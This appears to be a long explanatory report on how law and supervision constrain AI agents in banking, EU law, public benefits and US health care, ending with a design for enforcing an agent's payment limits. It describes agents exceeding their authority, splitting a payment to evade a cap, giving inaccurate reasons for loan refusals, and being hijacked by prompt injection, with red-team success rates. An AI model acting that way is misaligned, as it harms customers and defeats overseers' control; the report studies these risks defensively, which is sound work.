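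This duty is binding and has no exception for software. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a circular explaining that lenders using AI could tick reasons on the official sample form only if those were the real reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but Guda and colleagues point out that the duty comes from Regulation B itself and that amendments in 2026 left it unchanged.

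An agent can break this rule even when its decision is defensible. Suppose it reads an applicant's bank statements, mistakes a one-off car repair for a monthly expense and refuses the loan. Asked for a reason, it gives "insufficient income", a plausible option on the form. The notice is inaccurate even if the applicant's income was too low, because the agent did not refuse the loan because of income. A language model's explanation is weak evidence of what produced its answer, so the bank needs another record of the factors behind the decision.

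Prompt injection creates a similar problem. If an applicant's document contains a hidden instruction that changes the agent's decision, the bank will unknowingly give false reasons for that decision. Guda and colleagues therefore argue that an attack that would be a security incident in an ordinary chatbot becomes a legal breach in lending, and that the bank must be able to find and correct it afterwards. They add that reasons can get lost between agents. If one agent retrieves documents, another weighs them and a third decides, a log of the final answer does not show which document counted against the applicant.

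ECOA does not require a person to make the decision. A bank may let an agent refuse thousands of applicants a day on its own, provided that each refusal is lawful and each applicant can get accurate reasons. But if the bank cannot reconstruct the agent's reasons, it cannot lawfully send the notice, so the duty to give reasons limits the agent's autonomy.

### US guidance on models and agents

Until 2026, the main US supervisory standard for how banks test, monitor and govern their statistical models was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

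The three agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance to national banks, says these models were excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not an agent that reads the score, looks at some documents and refuses the applicant.

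The omission of agents from SR 26-2 matters less than it may seem, because the guidance is not binding. The agencies said they would not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Including agents would have given banks advice on testing them but no new duty to test them.

Binding laws, including ECOA, the market access rule and consumer protection law, still govern what agents do. Supervisors check compliance through ordinary examinations. According to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, examiners in June 2026 were relying on existing frameworks for models, suppliers and consumer protection, and were asking banks whether they had kill switches. By October their questions were more specific to agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability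 fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the three agencies wanted to know what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people take part in key decisions, and whether a bank can audit an agent's decisions and shut the agent down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who agree that the regulators were gathering information rather than telling banks what to do.

The main change since April came on 4 November 2026, when the OCC published a framework for its examiners that covers agents directly. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the term that a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence". By this it means the AI that banks use now, including quite simple agents.

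The OCC's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This fits the distinction between autonomy and agency, because the simple agent has more power to change things.

The OCC's framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the top tier, "Critical", while AI-assisted underwriting and unprompted messages from an agent to customers are in the next, "High". A use's tier depends partly on whether the bank can reverse an action and whether it can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory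 Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) also lists payment agents and systems that release fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) makes several suggestions that would turn a loosely described agent into a bounded one. It explains that a bank may define an agent's permitted actions in testable terms and treat anything outside them as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if a bank approves an agent to answer account queries and the agent refunds a fee, the bank has a failure to investigate even if the customer deserved the refund. This approach is sensible because the next unauthorised action may be harmful.

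Under the OCC's framework, a human reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop an agent's action, and clicking a button to approve it may not amount to meaningful oversight, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and having procedures to suspend the agent and reverse harm.

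All of this is guidance for examiners. It imposes no new requirements on banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that the wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A bank will probably still prepare answers to questions it knows its examiner may ask. Law firms that recommend this preparation also sell it, but their advice seems sound.

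In April the agencies also promised a formal request for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. No joint request had appeared by early December, but the FDIC has asked for comments on a narrower subject, its examinations of banks' information technology. In that request, the FDIC mentions agentic AI and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

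In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA said brokers should think about risks including agents that act without human validation, exceed their authority or leave steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. FINRA does not create duties through its annual reports, so Guda and colleagues overstate the guidance's status when they count it among the obligations that regulation imposes. The binding duty is in FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires a broker to supervise the people who work for it.

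### Britain, Singapore, India and the EU

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can discipline the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime is binding and covers an AI agent's work just as it covers a call centre's. The same is true of the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

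The Bank of England supervises banks' soundness through its Prudential Regulation Authority. Under its model-risk guidance, SS1/23, the authority has since May 2024 expected banks with approved internal capital models to make a senior manager responsible for model risk. The guidance defines a model broadly and, unlike SR 26-2, does not exclude generative AI. It sets out supervisory expectations rather than rules, but British supervisors do hold banks to such expectations.

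In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities.

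The second request addresses a real problem. The joint statement that four UK regulators made in October makes clear that an organisation is responsible for its agent, but managers also need to know which steps would count as reasonable. For example, they need to know whether it is enough to check 1% of an agent's decisions, or to retest the agent each time the supplier updates it. Without this guidance, cautious managers may ban useful agents, and careless managers may approve bad ones in the hope that a tribunal will find their steps reasonable.

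British supervisors have pressed banks harder on recovering from system failures. Khaleej Times reports that they are encouraging the largest banks to examine backup systems that are entirely separate from their main technology and could take over if it failed. The authorities plan to work with the industry rather than introduce new requirements.

Singapore has gone further towards AI-specific guidance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk that explicitly cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI use, and each firm would keep an inventory of its AI, assess how much harm each use could do and apply controls in proportion. MAS does not fine firms for departing from its guidelines, but it takes departures into account when judging how risky a firm is.

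The Reserve Bank of India published draft principles in August 2024 for the models that lenders use in credit decisions. Each lender would need a board-approved policy, and someone independent of a model's developers would have to validate the model, even if the lender bought it from outside. Outcomes would also need to be explainable and unbiased. Because the draft focuses on credit models, it fits a loan-scoring system much better than an agent that moves money.

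EU financial law is stricter, particularly about technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, prescribes terms for contracts with suppliers and lets European supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly. Firms that trade by algorithm must have pre-set limits and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in a 2024 statement that an investment firm's management body is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

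The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest euro-area banks, has focused on resilience. According to Khaleej Times, it gave banks until the end of October 2026 to draw up plans to counter AI-enabled cyber threats. Supervisors have also asked banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The EU's AI Act and data protection law add other duties, which the next section covers.

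### Who answers, who approves, what to record

| | Who answers for the agent | Which actions need a person | What the firm must record | Outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US** | The firm; a broker's chief executive certifies its market-access controls (binding) | More review as consequences grow (guidance) | Accurate reasons for refusing credit; market-access controls and reviews (binding); significant agent actions (guidance) | Brokers keep control of their financial limits (binding); banks consider visibility and contract terms (guidance) |
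| **UK** | The firm and a named senior manager (binding) | Left to the firm, within the manager's duty to take reasonable steps (binding) | Each senior manager's responsibilities (binding) | The firm stays responsible for outsourced work (binding) |
| **Singapore** | Board and senior management (proposed guidance) | Human oversight in proportion to risk (proposed guidance) | An inventory of AI uses (proposed guidance) | The firm's controls extend to bought-in AI (proposed guidance) |
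| **India** | The lender, under a board-approved policy (draft) | Independent validation of the model, rather than approval of each decision (draft) | Model documentation (draft) | The lender validates bought-in models too (draft) |
| **EU** | The management body (binding) | Staff must be able to cancel all algorithmic orders (binding) | Algorithmic trading activity; a register of technology contracts (binding) | Required contract terms and direct oversight of critical suppliers (binding) |

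The regulators agree most that a firm is responsible for what its agent does, even if it bought the agent from another company. Britain adds personal consequences for a named manager, which partly answers the argument that nobody can punish an agent. The US does something similar for brokers by requiring a certificate from the chief executive, although Knight's experience shows that a certificate does little without working controls.

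The financial rules described here are least specific about when a person must approve an action. None of them has a general list of decisions that an agent may never take alone. A bank that wants its agent to pay invoices of up to €500 without approval therefore has to provide its own justification for that limit, probably by calculating what review costs and what it saves.

Record-keeping duties mostly cover a firm's controls or customer outcomes, and seldom each step an agent takes. A broker can meet the market access rule's documentation requirement with a good description of the limits it sets. Regulation B requires more in practice, because a lender cannot accurately state the factors behind a refusal unless it kept track of them.

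### Do agents need their own rules?

The market access rule is a good example for regulators who prefer technology-neutral rules, because it restricts orders regardless of what sends them. The SEC did not have to foresee a fault like forgotten code on an eighth server to write the rule, and it could require the same caps on a trading agent without understanding language models.

SR 26-2 shows a risk of limiting guidance by type of technology, since it covers familiar statistical models but excludes newer systems that can do more. A rule aimed only at agents built on language models would have the opposite fault, because it would miss the OCC's simple rules-based agent that can start transactions. It would also need a definition of an agent, and writers on the subject have not agreed on one.

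But some supposedly neutral rules are written as if a person does the work. FINRA's supervision rule covers a broker's people. Banks usually enforce the principle of least privilege by reviewing whether each employee's permissions to use its systems match their job. The principle also applied to the agents that Guda and colleagues deployed at a lender, but they found that this kind of review did not work. The agents ran on service accounts with far more access than any single task needed, and reviewers could find no job role that justified the permissions.

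Traditional model testing and incident response can both miss problems with agents. A bank traditionally validates a model before using it and expects the same input to give the same output. But an agent may respond differently to similar requests, and its supplier may later change the underlying model. An agent can also make unauthorised payments while every system appears to be running normally, so an incident plan that starts only after an outage or a break-in would miss them.

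These are arguments for more detailed rules, though the rules need not be about AI. Brokers already had general duties to manage risk when the SEC added a specific rule in 2010 for one dangerous action, sending orders to a market. A banking regulator could do the same for payments that software starts. It could require the bank to reject any payment that would exceed a pre-set total, to keep that total under its own control, and to have an executive certify these controls each year. Such a rule would cover both a 20-line script and an advanced agent, and a bank would find it easier to follow than advice that controls "could" increase with the consequences.

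The main objection to detailed rules is that they go out of date, which is why the OCC calls its framework a living document and expects to revise it. This objection is stronger for rules about testing methods than for spending caps. A cap that made sense for a router in 2012 would still make sense for an agent in 2026, even if the right amount had changed.

Knight's year of non-compliance suggests a further condition, which is that banks show they can stop an agent in practice. A bank will usually say it has a kill switch if a supervisor asks. The supervisor would learn more from a drill in which the bank has to stop an agent during a busy hour, with payments half finished.

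Even when well enforced, rules of this kind apply to one firm at a time, so they do little about agents at many firms behaving alike. Gong lists supervisors' ability to observe agents' behaviour among the factors that shape market outcomes. Records that each firm keeps for itself add little to that ability.

Rules on suppliers have a gap too, because they cover the agents a bank buys but not those its customers bring. When the hospital's purchasing agent asks the bank to pay a distributor, the bank has no contract with the agent's developer, so it cannot demand notice of an update or inspect the agent's logs. US lawmakers have raised concerns about reports of outside agents taking unauthorised actions in customers' accounts, according to FedScoop. The OCC has noticed the problem, which Mayer Brown reports under the name "channel risk". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework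 for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank's plans for containing and recovering from failures may cover outside agents. A recovery plan helps after a bad payment, but to refuse the payment beforehand, the bank needs to recognise whose agent is asking and check what the hospital has authorised it to do.

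## What do the rules require outside finance?

Financial regulators worry most about what an agent can move or change, while the main European laws outside finance focus on how a decision affects a person. Under the EU's AI Act, the hospital's purchasing agent can spend €10,000 per order without being high-risk, but an agent that ranks applicants for nursing jobs is high-risk even if it can't send an email.

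### High-risk agents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is largely a product-safety law and does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act covers agents as AI systems and classifies them by use, so the same software can be subject to heavy requirements in one job and light ones in another. For example, an agent that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI.

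A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and border control. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document why. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

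In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific items to log, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It does not specify whether an agent that screens job applicants must log every document it reads.

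Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". Guda and colleagues conclude that an agent nobody has the power to stop does not meet this requirement, even if no one attacks it. The safe state matters too, because an agent that stops halfway through rescheduling a patient may have cancelled one appointment without booking another.

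Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action, except in biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that these oversight duties fit agents poorly, since agents are meant to work largely without people. The criticism is strong if oversight means watching every step, but weaker if a provider builds in limits and a stop control, which Article 14 allows.

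Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the system appears to present a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. Public bodies may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so a hospital whose agent runs on a supplier's servers should secure access to the logs in its contract.

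None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. Those for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late.

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment or benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
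| Systems already on the market at those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities and already on the market | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems is hard to apply to agents because it depends on whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change in design. If it is, few agents will stay exempt for long. If it isn't, an agent sold in 2027 could remain exempt for years while its behaviour changes a great deal. An agent's behaviour can also drift during use, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace that drift.

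### When a general-purpose agent gets a high-risk task

Suppose the hospital's staff use a general-purpose agent for email and documents, and a manager tells it to pick the best ten of 200 applicants for nursing jobs. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but the hospital didn't buy the agent for recruitment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an agent first by how its provider describes it. If the instructions, terms and marketing present the agent as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, it is high-risk from the start. Banning recruitment uses in the terms of service does not prevent this classification if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

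If the provider excluded recruitment clearly and consistently, the hospital may be responsible. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which include risk management and technical documentation. The draft does not settle whether one instruction from a manager changes the purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

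Gardhouse and colleagues note that under the July amendments the original provider must help the new one by supplying documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would therefore get the least help when it is most likely to be responsible.

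*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety test for agents, uses a similar hiring example and argues that the duties fall on the agent's provider. It relies on the Commission's view that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission means that a high-risk system remains high-risk in law even if a human reviewer is added. This doesn't show who is responsible when a user ignores a provider's clear exclusion of a particular use. The paper's argument works for an agent sold for every purpose, but not for one whose provider consistently ruled out hiring.

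Nannini and colleagues advise providers of general-purpose agents either to restrict high-risk uses, technically as well as by contract, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a fixed intended purpose suits agents badly, because an agent finds new routes to its goal. For example, a purchasing agent trying to cut waste might start comparing how many gloves each nurse uses, which could amount to monitoring workers, a use listed in Annex III. The agent can't make that comparison without access to staff records, so limiting its data also helps keep its legal classification stable.

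The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Decisions without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so organisations cannot wait for the AI Act before considering how much an agent may decide. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application can have such an effect, unlike ordering gloves.

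The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions with safeguards but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data.

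Article 22 does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* suggests that organisations can use this requirement to guide their plans for oversight under the AI Act. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, barely enough time to read an application.

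Courts have looked at what the human reviewer actually does. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under this ruling, if one agent in a chain scores job applicants and a manager almost always follows the scores, the scoring may already be an automated decision under Article 22, even if the manager signs off on the result.

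In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An organisation therefore needs to know how its agent reached a decision about a particular person.

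If a competent human reviewer has real power to change a hiring decision, the decision can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the hiring agent is still high-risk under the AI Act.

### Reasons and appeals in public bodies

A public body needs a legal power to make a decision, and it must often hear the person affected and give reasons. German federal law allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. An agent could calculate a fixed fee under such a statute, but it could not decide alone whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

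Discretion also makes an agent hard to test. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities when allocating scarce housing assistance. No single answer is clearly correct, so an accuracy score is a poor measure of how well the agent decided.

The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, and that the decision-maker must state the reasons for the decision. Later cases allow officials to hold the hearing after stopping some other benefits. Where the 1970 rule applies, an AI agent may find evidence that a claimant is no longer eligible, but it may not stop payments before the claimant has been offered a hearing.

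These duties suggest letting agents approve clear claims and sending likely refusals to an official. A wrong approval can still hurt a claimant if the agency later demands the money back, but a wrong refusal usually hurts more because the claimant loses rent money at once. Safin and Balta also cite research in which people saw fully delegated decisions as less fair than ones that involved a person, and trusted the responsible official less as a result.

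An appeal can undo an action, but tribunals can hear only a limited number of appeals. If an agent refuses 10,000 claims a day and 5% of the claimants appeal, the tribunal receives 500 new cases a day. A public body should limit how many claims an agent can refuse, as well as which ones, because a single bad update could produce more appeals in a week than the tribunal can hear in a year.

### Health care in the United States

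US federal law treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless an exception applies. One exception covers software that gives recommendations to a clinician, who must be able to review the basis for them independently. A clinical agent that acts without a clinician does not qualify for this exception. Software for administrative work, such as the purchasing agent, is generally not a device.

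The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does authorise software that works without a clinician interpreting its results. In 2018 it allowed IDx-DR to screen photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. In a study of 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. The software could only refer a patient to a specialist or recommend another screening in 12 months. The FDA could judge it on that one task, but an agent that plans its own steps is much harder to judge this way.

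Agents that handle patient data must also comply with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Security Rule binds most health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. These organisations must restrict access to people "or software programs" with access rights, give each user a unique identity, and record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. An agent that logs in with a nurse's account undermines these controls, because its actions will be recorded as the nurse's. HIPAA's Privacy Rule also limits many uses of data to the minimum necessary, though this limit doesn't apply when a provider requests data for treatment.

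HIPAA generally does not cover an agent that a patient chooses and runs. A hospital may have to send records to such an agent at the patient's request, and HIPAA's protections may no longer apply to that copy.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a 12-month pilot in which an agent made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions. The state relaxed some of its own rules for the pilot, but it cannot waive federal medical device law.

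The agent's limits mostly concern which drugs it may renew and for how long. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the agent renew medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent may not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. Pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables are excluded, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The agent checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and then recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

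The pilot is meant to give the agent more autonomy in three phases. Healthesystems reports that for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews renewals before they go to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients, the doctor reviews them afterwards. Becker's gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean far more reviews. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) adds that the second phase can start only once the agent has shown consistent safety in the first.

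Review after the event is more useful for a prescription than for a bank transfer. A doctor who finds a mistake the next day can call the patient, who may have taken only one of 90 tablets. This works only if the review is prompt and a single dose is not dangerous.

The evidence before launch was thin. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the company found its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an existing prescription is still right.

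In later results from actual renewals, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget. Doctors mostly agreed with its recommendations, but at that rate they would still have to handle more than a quarter of requests themselves. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since started an independent review.

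After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself rated the reported disagreements between the agent and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most, using a published scale of medical risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

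The planned pilot is too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%, using the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of patients. With no serious harm among 1,250 patients, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%. The pilot can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones, so the drug limits have to guard against those.

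In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. According to Hooper Lundy, the state refused because the agent was operating safely and doctors were still reviewing its work. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state's reply was reasonable for the first phase, but it does not address the board's concern about later phases. Doctors were still approving every renewal after the first five months, so the results so far come from a supervised agent.

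Another risk is that the patient's usual doctor may not learn of a renewal (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), although Doctronic sends the data to Surescripts, a network that other health-record systems can consult. In May the state's AI office considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). It compared the benefits of access with the information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may not read the whole record either.

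### Singapore's framework for any sector

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary and covers every sector. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists it alongside guidance on securing agents that Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued in October 2025. That guidance covers the risk that one agent impersonates another.

Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users to act responsibly. For the purchasing agent, the hospital would first choose a suitable task and restrict the agent's tools and data. It would also decide who answers for the agent's orders and which actions, such as irreversible payments, need approval. It would then test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor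 it, and would teach its buyers what the agent can do and when to step in.

This advice is more specific to agents than the AI Act is, and organisations can follow it now, but it has no penalties of its own. Because a written policy does not stop a payment, a hospital that adopts the framework still has to build its limits into the purchasing system.

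## How can an agent's limits be enforced?

To enforce limits on the purchasing agent, the hospital needs a check that every payment must pass and that the agent's language model can't change. The quickest way to limit the agent is to add a sentence to its instructions, such as "Never pay more than €10,000, and pay only approved suppliers", and the agent will usually comply. But the model processes that sentence as text, alongside the catalogues, emails and invoices it receives during the task, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the hospital's sentence if other text conflicts with it.

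### Why an instruction is not a limit

An instruction can fail even without an attacker. The model may split a €14,000 purchase into two payments of €7,000, or treat rented equipment as exempt from the rule. Prompt injection is another danger, because an attacker's text in an invoice reaches the model in the same form as the hospital's instructions. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that developers can tell a model to respect access boundaries, but the model has no reliable way to enforce them. AWS sells the controls outside the model that it recommends, but its argument also applies to controls from any other source.

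Models resist these attacks far better than they used to. In January 2025, researchers at NIST raised the success rate of attacks on one agent from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the most resistant model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

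Those low figures probably understate how often attacks would succeed in practice. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions, and Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in them, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it. A thief who wants the hospital's money can also tailor attacks to the model it uses. Repeated attempts help an attacker too. In an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

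Results also vary with the test and with how the attack arrives. In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which sets attacks inside long office tasks, found attack success rates from 2.4% to 91.4% across 22 models. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to the model in Anthropic's test, was 10.0%. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to find attacks that work, and Anthropic has a reason to publish tests that its models pass. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks typed directly into a chat but did worse when they arrived through tools and outside content. A distributor's catalogue reaches the purchasing agent the same way.

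Even if a fake invoice fools the model only 0.1% of the time, a thief who sends it to 1,000 hospitals can expect about one of them to pay. A system that rejects payments to unlisted accounts would block the theft at all 1,000, however easily the model is fooled.

### One payment, step by step

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of an agent that reads invoices and pays the small ones. Its sample rule allows a payment only if the agent and the employee it acts for both have the right roles, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The hospital could build something similar. Suppose the distributor has delivered 600 boxes of gloves and sent an invoice for €6,000.

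The agent first proposes the payment by outputting a request with the distributor's account number, the amount and the invoice number. It doesn't hold the hospital's banking password, so it has no other way to pay.

A policy check then compares the request with facts from other sources. This check is an ordinary program that the agent has no permission to edit.

| What the check reads | Where the fact comes from | The €6,000 payment |
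|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's credential and the login of the buyer it works for | Both may request payments |
| Amount | The request itself | Under the €10,000 cap |
| Payee | A supplier list that only the finance office can edit | The account belongs to the distributor |
| Purpose | The purchase order and the ward's delivery record | 600 boxes ordered, 600 received |
| Running total | The hospital's payment ledger | €31,000 in the past 24 hours, against a limit of €40,000 |

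The check allows this payment. It would refuse a payment to an account that isn't on the list, and it would hold this one for a buyer to review if the ward had recorded only 400 boxes.

Finally, a separate component makes the payment. It holds the banking password, pays exactly what the check allowed, only once, and returns the result to the agent.

The design can fail in several places. If the check accepted the agent's own description of the purpose, a hijacked agent would supply an acceptable one. If approval did not cover the exact account and amount, the agent could get approval for one payment and send another. If two requests for €6,000 each arrived together, the check could approve both against the same ledger total of €31,000, taking it to €43,000. The check therefore has to reserve the money for one request before it considers the next.

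The hospital also has to decide what happens when the check breaks down. The Coalition for Secure AI requires controls on highly capable agents to "fail closed", so nothing passes until the check works again or a person takes over. This will sometimes delay payments to suppliers, but otherwise the limit would disappear during a fault. It would then be as ineffective as Knight Capital's $2 million cap, which could not stop orders because it was not connected to the firm's order router.

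### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule produces the same result for the same request every time, and clever wording can't change it. But it works poorly when the decision depends on what a message means. A rule can block an email to an unknown address, but it can't easily detect whether an email to a known supplier reveals a patient's diagnosis, so developers add a second model to judge such cases.

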